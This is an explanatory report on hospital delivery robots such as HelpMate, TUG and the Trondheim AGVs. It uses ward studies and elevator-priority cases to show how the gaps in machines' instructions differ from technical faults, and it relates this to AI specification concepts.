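# What hospital delivery robots reveal about gaps in the instructions given to machines at work

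## How hospital delivery robots work and what a specification is

A hospital delivery robot is a wheeled machine that carries goods through a building without a driver. It brings meals, linen, medicines and supplies to the wards and takes away samples, dirty dishes and waste. Hospitals have used these robots for more than thirty years, so nurses, porters, kitchen workers and visiting researchers have had time to describe working beside them. Some deliveries go wrong because the robot breaks down. In other cases the robot follows its makers' instructions exactly, but the instructions left something out. Sometimes the people around it have reasons not to help. Fixing the problem requires knowing which of these happened, since a better sensor won't fix an incomplete instruction. Designers of AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own face much the same question.

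### From floor wires to a robot with an arm

The oldest type of hospital delivery robot is the automated guided vehicle (AGV), which follows predefined routes between fixed points. Many AGVs tracked a wire. *Handling real-world motion planning* (Evans, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 1992) describes HelpMate, a robot that Transitions Research Corporation was building to navigate much as a person does, with no wires in or on the floor. A machine that carries a map and can choose a path around obstacles is called an autonomous mobile robot (AMR). AMRs are more flexible than AGVs but somewhat less predictable, because people who share a corridor with a wire-guided vehicle know where it will go.

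NASA supported the work with seven small-business research awards. Danbury's hospital ran the first trial in 1991, according to Relias Media's *Automatic couriers revolutionize material transport at U.S. hospitals*. *HelpMate Robotics, Inc*, a US government review of the project, gives the company's count of about 150 HelpMates in use at roughly 100 American and Canadian hospitals by the late 1990s. The robot cost about $110,000, though most customers rented it for $4 to $6 an hour. After almost a decade of deployments, Engelberger remarked in *HelpMate, a service robot with experience* that much had been written about the robot's navigation but very little about how to bring such a machine into a workplace or how the people there would receive it.

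Aethon, a Pittsburgh company founded in 2001, built the next widely used machine, the TUG. The idea came from tugboats, according to Machine Design's *Robots making rounds*. A motorised base attaches to different carts and pulls them. Gold (2016) visited a fleet of 27 for *R2D2's next assignment*, at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) hospital at Mission Bay. Those robots had made more than 157,000 trips in a year, and the programme had cost about $6 million, including changes to the building. Aethon then counted about 120 US hospitals with TUGs. In 2019 it counted over 150 in the United States and elsewhere, according to *Robots make the rounds*, an article from the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC). Aethon's *We are robo-makers* reports 185,527 deliveries for one customer, University Health, in 2022–23.

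Moxi, from Diligent Robotics of Austin, Texas, also has an arm. It stands four and a half feet tall, with a torso, locking drawers in its base and a head-sized block with lights for eyes. Two hospitals used Moxi at the start of 2022 and 14 at the end, according to *Robots wheel their way into staff support roles at hospitals* (2023), from the Catholic Health Association of the United States (CHA). In August 2026, Diligent Robotics (2026) said that over 25 US hospitals used the robot, and it began to roll out a second version. Serve Robotics, which runs sidewalk delivery robots, had bought Diligent earlier that year.

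The field is still growing. PYMNTS's *Robots Give Hospitals More Capacity Without Adding Beds* (2026) lists new deployments in Florida and Indiana and a NEURA Robotics machine that moves empty beds, and notes that makers now tend to lease robots to hospitals instead of selling them. In Moscow, six robots in two hospitals made about 4,600 deliveries in their first three months, most of them for laboratories, according to city government figures in Moskva News Agency's *Ракова сообщила о первых итогах пилота с роботами-доставщиками в больницах Москвы* (2026). Nearly all these numbers come from makers or from the institutions that chose the machines. They show that the robots are in regular use, but they don't separate the trips a robot completed alone from those on which someone had to free it.

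### One delivery, step by step

HelpMate, TUG and Moxi differ in detail, but all three follow much the same steps to deliver medicines from a hospital pharmacy to a ward.

A delivery starts when a person decides to send something by robot. HelpMate's users answered questions on a keypad, which the firm's marketing director compared in Relias Media to using a cash machine. Staff at MacNeal Hospital near Chicago summon Moxi from iPad kiosks. At Mercy Hospital Jefferson in Missouri, according to CHA, the pharmacist Rachel Handrahan can assign each drawer of a TUG to its own stop. Someone then loads the goods. The robot receives a list of destinations and a rule about who may open which drawer. The pharmacist is still responsible for making sure the right bag is in the drawer and for knowing whether the patient needs it in ten minutes or by evening.

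The next step is choosing a route. HelpMate selected a path from a stored map of the hospital. For the TUG, Aethon maps the building and does the programming before the robots go live, then monitors them remotely. A map of this sort records walls, doors, elevators and stops, but not that a certain corridor fills with beds every morning at eight. That fact gets into the instructions only if somebody thinks of it.

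Doors and elevators need their own equipment because a robot without an arm cannot press a button. HelpMate called an elevator by radioing a control box in the elevator room. It waited until the system sensed that the car was empty, then drove in, turned around, sent the car to the chosen floor and released it for general use on the way out. Under this procedure, the robot rides alone and nobody else can use the car until it leaves, but people in the lobby must decide what to do when one of them needs the car more urgently than the robot does.

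HelpMate used sonar and cameras to keep its distance from obstacles, and its drive cut out at once if anything touched its bumper. A Mercy manager explains in HEC Media's *High-Tech TUG Robots at Mercy Hospital St. Louis Help Nurses* that a TUG stops for a person, waits in case the person walks around it, and steers around things that stand still. Gold reported that when a visitor at UCSF stepped into a TUG's path to test this, the robot came straight at her and stopped two feet away. If the way stays blocked, the robot plays a recording. The TUG's is "Please step aside", and HelpMate's was "My way is blocked; please move the obstacle." Whoever is nearby then has a small extra job, whatever else they were doing. A UCSF nurse also told Gold that two TUGs sometimes got stuck in what the nurses called a "Tug of war", each waiting near the nurses' station for the other to pass.

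The handover is the moment when goods pass between robot and person at the ward. A TUG at MedStar Washington Hospital Center sends a message for someone to come and unload it, AAMC reports. At Mercy Hospital Jefferson, the robot waits up to ten minutes before driving on to its next stop, and a drawer opens only with a staff member's ID and fingerprint. Someone with access therefore has to notice the robot and be free within that time. Whoever set the limit judged how long a busy ward may keep the next ward waiting, and the robot applies that limit at every stop, whatever the hour. The robot's task usually ends before the goods reach the patient. Staff at Scripps Memorial Hospital La Jolla follow their TUGs on iPads, meet them in the elevator lobby and take the meals to patients themselves, according to Scripps.

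Finally the robot returns to its base to recharge. A run with several stops can take more than an hour, and the robot brings back anything that nobody collected. Handrahan can follow the robot from her desktop and check who opened each drawer, so it is up to her to catch missed deliveries. HelpMate's makers had foreseen part of this problem. *HelpMate Robotics, Inc* gives "There is no one here to sign for the parts" as an example of what the robot should be able to report to a supervisor. In the rest of this report, "support work" means the loading, unloading, cleaning, escorting and rescuing that people do so that a robot can finish its task.

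### Ideal, design and revealed specification

The drawer assignments, the map, the elevator rule and the ten-minute limit are all part of the robot's specification. In AI research, the word has both narrow and broad uses. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), a brief for policymakers, uses it for the task of conveying to a machine learning system what its designers want, and concentrates on the objective function, the formula that scores how well the system is doing. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company DeepMind, uses it more broadly, to cover the environment in which a system learns, the reward it receives and the training procedure. The broad use works better for delivery robots, because many of the instructions from their makers and owners are settings or rules with no score attached. In this report, a specification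 is everything a machine has been told, in code, settings or objectives, about what to do and what to avoid.

Ortega and Maini of DeepMind set out three senses of "specification" in 2018, and Rudner and Toner explain them with a robot that has to move a mug. The ideal specification is what people want to happen, which is that the mug arrives at the right place in reasonable time and nothing breaks. The design specification is what the engineers build in, for instance a formula that rewards keeping a distance from other objects and penalises slowness or a wrong position. The revealed specification is what the robot then does. Rudner and Toner also apply the terms to a company whose leaders want employees to understand some topic (the ideal specification) and order everyone to attend a training session once a year (the design specification). The employees sit through the session and mostly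 ignore it (the revealed specification).

The design specification for the medicine delivery is easy to write down: drive to the ward, announce arrival, wait ten minutes, go on. The ideal specification is harder, partly because it is unclear whose ideal counts. Kenton and colleagues define it as what the designer intended, and the designer may have intended exactly ten minutes, with no input from the nurse who needed twelve. They raise the question of whether a system should serve the wishes of one person, a company or everybody, but do not settle it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a survey of research needs, uses the term validation for the missing check, which is whether the specification itself meets the needs of "the user, developer, or society". Its successor, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), lists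 verification, the check that a system meets its specification, as separate work. A delivery robot can pass verification on every run and still fail validation because the specified wait is too short for the nurse.

A specification gap is a difference between a machine's instructions and what the people affected needed from it. This includes designers' mistakes as well as needs they never heard of. A technical fault is a failure to do what the specification says, such as a robot getting lost.

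Gaps in this sense are easy to find on paper, because any specification omits nearly everything about a hospital. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an incomplete specification is not necessarily unsafe, and that whether an omission does damage depends on the task, the surroundings and the actions available to the system. The paper is about far larger dangers, but the point also applies to hospital robots. TUGs, for example, presumably have no instructions about birthday parties, and this has probably never mattered. It makes more sense to start with problems people actually had and work backwards to the gaps.

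### Norms, workarounds and situated action

Much of what a specification omits consists of unstated norms, which are rules that people in a workplace follow and expect others to follow, though nobody has written them down. For example, hospital staff are expected to let a bed with a patient in it go first, avoid leaving carts in front of emergency equipment, and keep their voices down at night. A new porter learns these rules within weeks by watching others and getting told off, but a delivery robot has only the rules that somebody thought to put in.

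The anthropologist Lucy Suchman gave a general reason to expect such omissions in her 1987 book *Plans and Situated Actions*. She argued that plans do not determine what people do. A canoeist may plan a route through rapids, which helps with getting into position, but then steers by responding to the current. Suchman called this situated action, meaning action shaped by the circumstances at hand. A porter told to take samples to the laboratory works the same way. An autonomous robot also adjusts to circumstances, but only to those its makers anticipated, which are mainly geometric. It can find a way around a parked bed, for example, but has no information about why the bed is there.

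Someone has to do the work that a specification leaves out. Anselm Strauss, a sociologist who studied hospitals, used the term "articulation work" for coordinating people and tasks and getting work back on track when something goes wrong. *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration at Work* (Tornbjerg Eriksen, 2023) uses Strauss's concept and Suchman's to study service staff and mobile robots at three Danish hospitals. Supporting robots is largely articulation work, and it is easy to overlook because such work seldom appears in job descriptions.

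A workaround is an unofficial way of getting work done when the official way obstructs it. *I know I shouldn't but …* (2025), a study of nurses and medication software on six wards of two Australian hospitals, treats workarounds as one form of articulation work. The researchers mapped the official procedure at each hospital, observed 91 shifts for departures from it, and held interviews and focus groups. The study had 113 participants. Nurses saw workarounds both as the mark of an expert who puts the patient first and as rule-breaking that endangered patients and themselves. Some denied using or tolerating workarounds that the researchers had routinely observed. The study attributes much of this to rules and technologies that managers design around work as they imagine it, without asking the people who do it.

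Those nurses were dealing with software, so the study is evidence about delivery robots only by analogy. The analogy seems fair, though, and it suggests caution about relying on official records. According to the study, workarounds almost never make it into official documents. If an aide props a door open every morning so that the robot can get through, the robot's log will show an on-time delivery, and the gap in its instructions will go unnoticed until the aide is away.

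### A test for sorting failures

The definitions suggest a simple test for any reported problem, which is whether it would remain if the robot had done exactly what it was told. If it would, there is a specification gap. Otherwise, there is a technical fault. A third possibility to check is that people knowingly refused to cooperate, since a working robot with sensible instructions still fails if nobody will unload it.

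A robot might be instructed to bring antibiotics to a ward at seven in the morning, wait ten minutes and then drive on. If the nurses are all behind a closed door for the change of shift, the robot plays its message to an empty corridor and leaves with the drugs. This is a specification gap, because the robot followed its instructions exactly and a patient's dose is still late. If the nurses are at the desk but the robot loses its position one floor down and never arrives, the failure is a technical fault, because the nurses would have had the drugs if the robot had followed its instructions. If the robot arrives on time and the nurses hear it but stay where they are, having agreed among themselves that unloading is the pharmacy's job, the failure is refusal.

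Real cases are less clear-cut. Refusal often stems from a gap; perhaps nobody asked those nurses whether they had time to unload a robot at seven. A technical fault can also involve a gap, since somebody could have told the lost robot to call for help after five minutes. It is probably best to apply the test to each problem separately. If a robot gets lost and then stands silent for an hour because its instructions provide for nothing else, getting lost is a fault and the silence is a gap.

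A harder problem is that the test requires knowing the robot's instructions. Witnesses describe behaviour, but the design specification is in the maker's code and the hospital's settings. The UCSF nurse who described the "Tug of war" to Gold had also seen TUGs run into computers and glass doors. Hitting a glass door looks like a fault even to a bystander, because no reasonable instruction would call for it. But when two robots each wait for the other to pass, a bystander cannot tell whether both are following the rule about waiting or one has a bad sensor.

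The line is even less clear when a robot learns from data. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats learning as a source of failure separate from specification and execution, because a system can be given a sound objective and still learn the wrong behaviour in training. This rarely happens with a machine that runs mostly on written rules. But Moxi's maker trains its newer software on the fleet's experience, so what such a robot "was told" includes data that no one has read in full.

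## The same robot on two kinds of hospital ward

Most accounts of delivery robots describe one machine in one setting, which makes it hard to tell how much of a complaint is about the machine and how much about the setting. *Robots in Organizations* (Mutlu and Forlizzi, 2008) describes an American hospital where the same robot served both medical and post-natal wards. Staff on the medical wards resisted it, and some people kicked it. Staff on the post-natal wards made it part of their routine and grew fond of it.

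Bilge Mutlu and Jodi Forlizzi, at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, used ethnography, in which researchers study a group by watching its members and talking to them. According to *Assistive robotic systems in nursing care*, a review of 47 publications by Ohneberg, Stöbich and colleagues (2023), they analysed the material by grounded theory, which means building categories from the field material instead of testing a hypothesis chosen beforehand. This suits the subject, since nobody could have listed in advance everything about a robot that might bother a nurse. It also means that the study offers an explanation of the difference between the wards but doesn't measure how large each cause was.

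The robot was one of Aethon's TUGs, and it announced its arrival aloud. The medical wards included oncology, which popular accounts of the study tend to single out.

### Patients, workload and corridors

Mutlu and Forlizzi attribute the difference to the patients. People on an oncology ward are seriously ill and may need urgent attention, whereas most new mothers and babies are well. According to the paper, this affected the staff's workflow and goals, how they dealt with one another, and how they used the space.

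Boinot (2010), in *A robot as a co-worker?*, describes the workflow problem most clearly. The robot ran at fixed hours and needed a person to load it, for example with linen. Oncology staff often had to drop a task to take a patient to the operating room, so nobody might be there when the robot arrived, and the job did not get done. They came to see it as an inefficient worker that could not respond to anything urgent. The post-natal ward had fewer crises, and its maintenance worker never had to move patients and was always around to load the linen.

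That maintenance worker may explain much of the difference between the wards. Loading is support work, and the robot's schedule depended on someone being free to do it. Someone was free every day on the post-natal ward, but on the oncology ward this was true only when nothing urgent was happening, which could not be relied on. The schedule was the same on both wards, so anyone who checked it on the post-natal ward would have found nothing wrong.

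Interruptions also caused trouble. Ohneberg and colleagues report that nurses on the medical ward had a particular bond with their patients because of the illnesses they treated, and that they worked amid stress and noise. A delivery that required their attention took them away from a patient who needed them. Obstetrics nurses described their relationship with the same robot as positive, helpful and friendly.

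Medical staff also felt that the robot brought them more trouble than benefit. This is partly a political matter, because it depends on whose time the hospital is trying to save. If a robot carries drugs to a ward, the pharmacy no longer has to send a person, but a nurse may have to leave a patient to open the drawer. The hospital can save time overall even if the nurse loses some. Ohneberg and colleagues find the same complaint in a 2011 study of TUGs in intensive care, where the new way of delivering medicines gave nurses extra tasks and made them less willing to accept the robot.

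Crowded corridors made things worse on the medical wards, where the robot broke down among the heavy traffic and equipment or ran into staff, patients and visitors. This happened less often in obstetrics. Staff on both kinds of ward disliked it when the robot stopped in a corridor for several minutes, because they feared it would be in the way in an emergency. Even people who liked the robot said this, so a bad mood on the oncology ward is unlikely to explain the complaint. Stopping when it cannot proceed is a sensible safety rule for a robot, but a stationary robot can itself be a hazard in a hospital corridor.

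### An announcement at the wrong moment

*How do people react to a robot colleague?*, a Bakadesuyo blog post that reproduces a New Scientist report on the study, has the best-known example. A member of the nursing staff was on the phone when the robot announced itself, and replied, "Would you shut the hell up? Can't you see I'm on the phone?" The same person threatened to kick the robot in its camera if it said "TUG has arrived" again.

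The robot had been told to announce its arrival, and it did so correctly. Perfect speakers and navigation would have produced the same scene, so this was a specification gap, not a technical fault. The nurse asked whether the robot could see that the phone was in use, but nothing in its instructions depended on that.

It helps to write down what a better rule would have to weigh. Let *c* be the cost of interrupting someone now, *d* the cost of each minute that the delivery waits, and *t* the number of minutes until that person would be free anyway. Speaking up is worthwhile when

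*d* × *t* > *c*.

For a load of clean linen, *d* is close to zero and the robot should wait. For an antibiotic that is already late, it may be right to interrupt a phone call. The TUG ignored these differences and announced every arrival, which is what a robot should do if *c* is always zero. On a relaxed ward *c* often is near zero, so the rule worked well there. Mutlu similarly explains that the robot's unvarying manner happened to suit the post-natal ward, while oncology staff saw it as demanding.

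The quantity *d* is the easiest of the three to supply. The pharmacist who loads the drawer knows whether the drug is urgent and could enter that along with the destination. The other two are harder. A microphone could detect that somebody is talking, but not whether the call is about lunch or a change of dose, and people on the phone rarely know when they will finish. The robot would also need to know whom it was interrupting. A spoken announcement reaches everybody in earshot, including people who cannot open the drawer. Sending a message to one person's phone, as MedStar Washington Hospital Center does, spares the others but still interrupts that person.

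A robot that waits politely for the right moment may never get one. Matsumoto, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), who study robots in emergency departments, report that staff there are interrupted as often as once every six minutes, and that it is unclear what, if anything, a robot should do while a health worker is dealing with someone else's interruption. At that rate, a robot with a ten-minute limit at each stop, like the one at Mercy Hospital Jefferson, could easily spend its whole visit waiting for a pause and then leave without delivering the medicine.

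Some cruder remedies don't require the robot to understand the ward. It could announce itself once and then switch to a light, or have a button that silences it. Each ward could also choose its own volume. Any of these would probably have prevented the outburst, though some deliveries would have gone unnoticed for a while. It seems likely that much of the problem came from giving every ward the same rule.

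Another complaint concerned right of way. "It doesn't have the manners we teach our children," said one interviewee, who found it insulting to stand aside for patients while the robot "just barrels right on". Aethon's engineers designed TUGs to stop before hitting people, but avoiding a collision is different from giving way. A porter who walked straight at a patient, stopped two feet short and asked the patient to move would be reprimanded even without touching anyone. Staff followed an unstated norm that patients go first, but the robot was instructed only to avoid collisions.

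The TUG did have some scripted courtesies. Besides asking people to step aside, it said "thank you" after a delivery, according to NBC News' *Robots gaining traction in hospitals*. These evidently did not help much on the oncology ward, where people said they felt disrespected. Politeness at work depends largely on timing and on who yields to whom, which are much harder to specify than a "please" is to record.

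### What the comparison controls for

The robot's design cannot fully explain the hostility on the medical wards, because post-natal staff worked with the same robot and liked its voice. The wards were also in one hospital, so differences between hospitals in management, supplier or local culture cannot explain it either. Most studies of workplace robots cannot rule out as much. This makes the case close to a natural experiment, in which circumstances change one factor and leave others the same.

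Medical wards had sicker patients, more interruptions, more crowded corridors and nobody on hand to load linen, so comparing the two kinds of ward cannot show how much each of these differences contributed. Nobody assigned staff to wards at random either, and people who choose oncology may differ from people who choose post-natal care in ways that affect how they take to a talking robot.

The robot also performed worse on the oncology ward, even though the hardware was the same. It broke down and hit things more often in the crowded corridors there. People might forgive bad manners in a robot that always turns up, and the oncology staff's remarks about rudeness could partly be annoyance about blocked corridors. Alternatively, staff who already felt insulted may have been quicker to remember the collisions.

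A hospital could separate some of these causes cheaply. It could turn off the spoken announcement on an oncology ward in alternate weeks, or lend the ward someone to load the robot for a month, and count the complaints. If complaints fell with the extra help but not with the announcement off, the main problem would be staff workload rather than the way the robot addresses people.

*Adapting a General Purpose Social Robot for Paediatric Rehabilitation through In-situ Design*, a 2017 paper on a therapy robot for children, cites the study only to show that hospital staff who had more important things to do rejected delivery robots. It leaves out the wards that liked the robot, and so omits the evidence that the same instructions can be adequate in one place and inadequate in another.

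A busy ward can also be satisfied with its robot. Sinai Hospital in Baltimore put four TUGs into service in 2008. Linda Covert, the clinical leader of its orthopaedic and neuro-trauma unit, told LifeBridge (2008), the hospital's parent organisation, that medicines now arrived faster and the nurses were pleased. She said the robot rarely got confused, that the pharmacy responded quickly when it did, and that the TUGs had encouraged nurses to keep the hallways clear. Covert was a manager speaking to her employer's own publication soon after the robots' debut, which makes her a more favourable source than a nurse talking to an ethnographer. Even so, her account shows that the robots needed support work from people. Nurses kept the hallways clear, and the unit had a pharmacy extension to call when a TUG was in trouble. The staff apparently thought the faster medicines were worth the extra work.

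Wider reviews suggest that the workplace matters in other hospitals too. Rasmussen, Schneider-Kamp and colleagues (2024), in *New colleague or gimmick hurdle?*, reviewed 40 studies of hospital employees and robots of many kinds, and identified seven barriers and seven things that help. Most of the barriers centred on organisational matters. The review included only work published after the start of 2009, so its result does not depend on Mutlu and Forlizzi's earlier paper.

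Ohneberg and colleagues list only three studies of the TUG, including Mutlu and Forlizzi's, though well over a hundred hospitals have bought or leased the robot. *The translation and implementation of robotics and embodied AI in healthcare*, a 2025 editorial, overstates the lack of evidence when it says that no peer-reviewed publication had presented evidence on the usefulness of either the TUG or Moxi.

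### How jobs shape what people see

Comparing wards leaves out differences between people on the same ward. In one morning, a nurse may unload the robot, a pharmacist may send the same robot on a delivery, and a cleaner may have to get a trolley past it.

Three years before Mutlu and Forlizzi's paper, *Robots, Gender & Sensemaking* (Siino and Hinds, 2005) examined how the segregation of men and women into different jobs affects the way workers make sense of a mobile autonomous robot. Organisational researchers use "sensemaking" to mean how people work out what an unfamiliar thing is and what it means for them. Job segregation makes it harder to explain why reactions differ between occupations. If most nurses in a hospital are women and most of its technicians are men, a difference between nurses and technicians could come from the work, from gender, or from each job's standing in the hospital.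 Segregation also matters for specification, because the people who set up a robot are more likely to hear from some of these groups than from others.

A Swedish study looked more closely at what people think a robot is. In 2011, a team that included Sara Ljungblad brought a robot called RobCab to a small hospital (Scienceline, 2013). The robot was squat and lime-green, with trays inside for blood samples. The nurses met it during a coffee break, signed consent forms and joked that it looked like a French cartoon character. The researchers sent it on its first errand and it came back with a box of chocolates, but Ljungblad recalled that at first the nurses "didn't really appreciate having it there".

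In the subtitle of the resulting paper, *Hospital robot at work*, Ljungblad, Kotrbova and colleagues (2012) ask whether the robot was something alien or an intelligent colleague. According to the summary in *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help*, a 2026 paper on dispatch rules that call on busy staff, hospital staff alternated between treating it as an alien object, a machine, a worker and a work partner.

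These views carry different expectations, which help explain what Mutlu and Forlizzi heard. People who see the robot as a machine expect it to work and call for repairs when it doesn't, while those who see it as a worker expect it to do its share and know when to be quiet. The oncology staff's complaints were mostly of the second kind. People don't expect manners from an ordinary laundry cart, but one that talks and drives itself invites comparison with a colleague, and it compares badly. On the post-natal ward, the same comparison led to the robot being called "my buddy". Mutlu concluded that designers who give a robot human-like abilities such as speech must also design the social behaviour to go with them. Rasmussen and colleagues also call the role of anthropomorphism in hospital robots ambivalent.

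One response would be to make the robot less like a person, for example by replacing its speech with a plain chime, which raises fewer expectations. The chime would still interrupt phone calls, and staff would still have to load the linen, so the change would reduce the insult to staff more than their workload. Georgadarellis (2026), an observational study of nurses' work, suggests that robots are currently best suited to auxiliary and background roles. Carrying linen along a corridor is such a role, but somebody still has to attend to the robot whenever it needs a drawer opened.

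The other response is to specify the robot separately for each place. *Towards Considerate Embodied AI*, a 2026 study, had 22 participants from three kinds of healthcare setting design robots. Delivery came up in all three settings but for different purposes, and in the emergency department it was often critical because patients needed urgent care. The study's guidelines call for robots that are attuned to their context and responsive to social dynamics. This is sensible but hard to turn into instructions for a robot, because somebody would have to study each ward's context, roughly as Mutlu and Forlizzi did in their ethnography, and do it again when the ward changes. Comparing occupations takes similar work, and researchers in Danish hospitals later did some of it with kitchen staff, porters and laboratory technicians.

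### What Aethon did with the findings

After New Scientist covered the research, the University of Wisconsin–Madison, which Mutlu had by then joined, announced in February 2010 that Aethon "is using these findings to improve the robot's design" (*Mutlu's work on robots in NewScientist*, 2010). The announcement doesn't mention any specific change, so it is evidence that Aethon took an interest but not that oncology wards got a quieter robot. The TUGs at UCSF were still asking people to step aside in 2016.

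Aethon has since described a different kind of adaptation, in which hospitals personalise their robots. The company presents this as fitting the robot to the hospital's culture. Albany Medical Center named its robots after famous robots, while UCSF and Children's Hospital Boston gave theirs names and decorated skins. This may well make people fonder of a robot, and it costs very little. But the name and skin stay the same on every ward, and they don't affect when the robot speaks or who has to unload it.

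## Robots with priority in the elevators of a Norwegian hospital

St. Olavs Hospital in Trondheim, Norway, also gave its delivery robots a personality by having them speak the strong local dialect. People found this funny, but some nurses complained that the robots could take over an elevator while somebody was using it.

The hospital brought in 21 AGVs from Swisslog Healthcare in 2006 and was the first in Scandinavia to use such vehicles, according to Norwegian SciTech News' *An automated box on wheels*. They carry food, medical equipment and rubbish along set routes and navigate by laser. Roger Søraa and Marianne Fostervold, of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, published a study of them in 2021, *Social domestication of service robots*. Fostervold and her colleagues had originally planned to study how people coped with the hospital's modernised buildings, not robots. They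 followed staff, patients and visitors around the Women and Children's Centre and asked where they were going, why they went that way and how they felt. People could raise any topic in the interviews, and they kept bringing up the robots.

Nobody asked these people for an opinion on robots, so their praise and complaints are probably more sincere than answers to a robot survey would be. But a study of this kind can't show how common either was.

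### A stuck robot and a patient in the basement

One father was walking the corridors after learning that his child's cancer was terminal. He saw a robot stuck between some trolleys, moving back and forth and telling them, "I am a hospital robot! You need to move!" It made him smile, and he told the researchers it was a bright moment in a dark time. Children who attended school in the hospital were assigned to find and identify the robots. Søraa attributes much of the robots' charm to their dialect and its contrast with the elevators' polite female voice and standard Norwegian.

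The father's story complicates the comparison between oncology and post-natal wards in Mutlu and Forlizzi's study. His situation was as bad as anyone's on an oncology ward, and he enjoyed the robot. But he had no task for it to interrupt and wasn't waiting for anything it carried. This fits the view that the oncology staff turned against their TUG more because of their workload than because of the ward's sadness, although one man's remark is weak evidence.

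The nurse in the other story did have a task, moving a patient from recovery. "I was told by a robot that I had to leave the elevator," she said. She and the patient had to get out in the basement and wait until the robot had finished.

Norwegian SciTech News explains that the robots' makers initially set them to override all other users of an elevator. The override worked, so the problem was a gap in the specification. Unlike the TUG's badly timed announcement, where probably nobody had thought about phone calls, the Trondheim rule was a decision to put robots before everyone else. Whoever made it was presumably thinking of staff and visitors, not a patient already in the elevator. Søraa says robots should not be able to take over an elevator when sick patients need one, even if doing so may not seem like much of a problem. The article doesn't say what rule replaced the original.

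### Trying to complete the rule

Written as a plain instruction, the Trondheim rule would be something like this:

> When a robot needs an elevator, clear the elevator and give it to the robot.

The obvious fix is to add "unless a patient is in it". That would have spared the nurse, provided the elevator could detect her patient. A load sensor can't distinguish a patient in a bed from a full linen trolley. A camera could recognise a bed, but the bed might be empty, and some patients walk. The most reliable method would be for the nurse to signal that she has a patient with her, using a badge or a button.

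Suppose an emergency team is running to a cardiac arrest. Their patient is four floors up, not with them, so the rule needs a second exception. Or suppose the robot is carrying a blood sample that a surgeon is waiting for, and the patient in the elevator has half an hour to get to a routine scan. The patient exception now arguably gives the wrong answer and needs an exception of its own. Or suppose a visitor in a wheelchair is waiting at the doors, who is neither a patient nor a member of staff but can't take the stairs. Most people would let the visitor go ahead of a robot with lunch trays, but many would ask the visitor to wait if the robot had the blood sample and another elevator was working.

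| Who needs the elevator | What the system would have to know |
|---|---|
| Nurse with a patient | Whether someone is in the bed, and how long that person can safely wait |
| Emergency team | That they are answering a call, preferably before they reach the doors |
| Robot with a sample | What is in the drawer, and when the laboratory needs it |
| Visitor in a wheelchair | That the stairs are impossible, and whether another elevator is free |

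The list could also include a woman in labour, a visitor who can't stand for long, or a technician on the way to repair a ventilator, and no one planning ahead would think of every case.

Ranking users has the same problem as listing exceptions. Putting patients before samples is wrong for the routine scan, but the reverse order is wrong for nearly everyone else. The ranking would have to reflect how much a minute's delay matters in each case, as with the announcement rule for the TUG. A hospital's computers already hold some of this information, such as the urgency of a laboratory order, but nothing about the visitor. In Oslo University Hospital's *Simulering Nye Rikshospitalet* (2025), the planning assumptions for a new hospital in Oslo give every cart one of three priority levels, but these only rank carts against other carts.

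A first come, first served rule would avoid ranking anybody, but even this is harder to program than it sounds. In *Socially Acceptable Robot Navigation Across Dedicated and Shared Infrastructure*, Colombino, Gallo and colleagues analysed about 16 hours of video from the elevator lobby of a research laboratory. People followed the rule only weakly. They drifted towards the middle of the lobby, moved to whichever door seemed likely to open next, and sometimes lost their turn when a different one opened. A robot would have to work out whose turn it was from people's posture, gaze and position, and keep revising its conclusion.

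The same research group, at NAVER LABS Europe, later tried to teach a robot where to stand while it waits, which is only one part of this. *Robots Waiting for the Elevator* (Racca, Willamowski and colleagues, 2025) lists nine norms, including keeping a polite distance, leaving the buttons accessible and not standing in front of the doors. Another is to wait where one can see inside the elevator, which is difficult without standing in front of the doors. Because the norms conflict, a robot can't obey them all, so the researchers had experts mark acceptable waiting places in 125 computer-generated scenes and trained small models on the results. The experts marked separate places for a robot that should yield and one that should go first, but someone still had to decide which the robot should do.

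### Empty cars, reserved elevators and signs

An incomplete list of exceptions matters less if the robot's default behaviour is harmless. HelpMate, for example, took control of an elevator only once it was empty. Under that rule, the nurse and her patient would have finished their ride, as would the patient going for a routine scan, and the system would only have needed to detect that the elevator was occupied. The gap in Trondheim therefore didn't come from a limit on what machines could detect in 2006.

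Oslo University Hospital's *Konseptkort Logistikk og forsyning AGV* (2023), a guide for staff, describes a similar rule. Robots may use an elevator only if it is empty, and nobody else can use it while a robot is inside. Sharing an elevator with a robot can be dangerous. A medical student wrote to Boing Boing (2009) about a warning sign at Stanford Hospital that read "Do Not Board the Elevator with the Robot." The student had shared an elevator with the robot, which was the size of a washing machine and delivered X-ray films. When the doors closed, it spun around to face the exit and nearly knocked the student down.

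The empty-car rule protects people already inside an elevator more than those waiting in the lobby, particularly in Oslo, where the system reserves elevators ahead of time so that one is ready when the robot arrives. An emergency team could be unable to use an empty elevator because it is reserved for a robot delivering towels.

Some hospitals avoid the conflict by giving robots their own elevators. Karolinska University Hospital in Solna, Sweden, does this for its 29 AGVs so that they don't disturb patients and staff, according to *Meet your new colleague*, an account by Coor, the company that runs them. The 2025 plans for Oslo reserve two groups of elevators in each building for robots and allow other uses only for evacuation and moving acute patients. Trondheim's original rule lacked this exception, but it may still be too narrow, because a patient leaving recovery, like the one in the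 nurse's story, might not count as acute. Separate elevators also cost money and take up space, and a hospital that needs them for patients at busy times can't easily spare them. In one recent simulation, deliveries depended heavily on elevator capacity.

Danbury Hospital in Connecticut, where HelpMate had its first trial, uses signs to give robots priority. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (Siwek and Świetlicka, 2026) reproduces a 2024 photograph of a delivery robot there, waiting at service elevators marked "Robot Has Priority". Taken literally, the sign states the same rule as the one in Trondheim. But it is addressed to people, who make exceptions without being told to. Presumably no one at Danbury thinks an emergency team must stand back for a robot. The same rule in an elevator's control software would have no exceptions unless a programmer added them.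 The photograph doesn't show what priority, if any, the robot has when people ignore the sign.

People don't always follow their own norms either. Yale New Haven Hospital's *Reminder* tells employees that patients have priority in the patient transport elevators, and that staff should accept "gentle reminders" to step out for them. The hospital probably published it because some staff weren't giving way. But a reminder depends on someone in the elevator seeing the patient and speaking up, and speaking up would not have helped the nurse in Trondheim.

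### Why a robot can't always give way

The opposite rule, that a robot should always yield, can keep the robot from ever leaving a busy floor, although the rule is appealingly simple.

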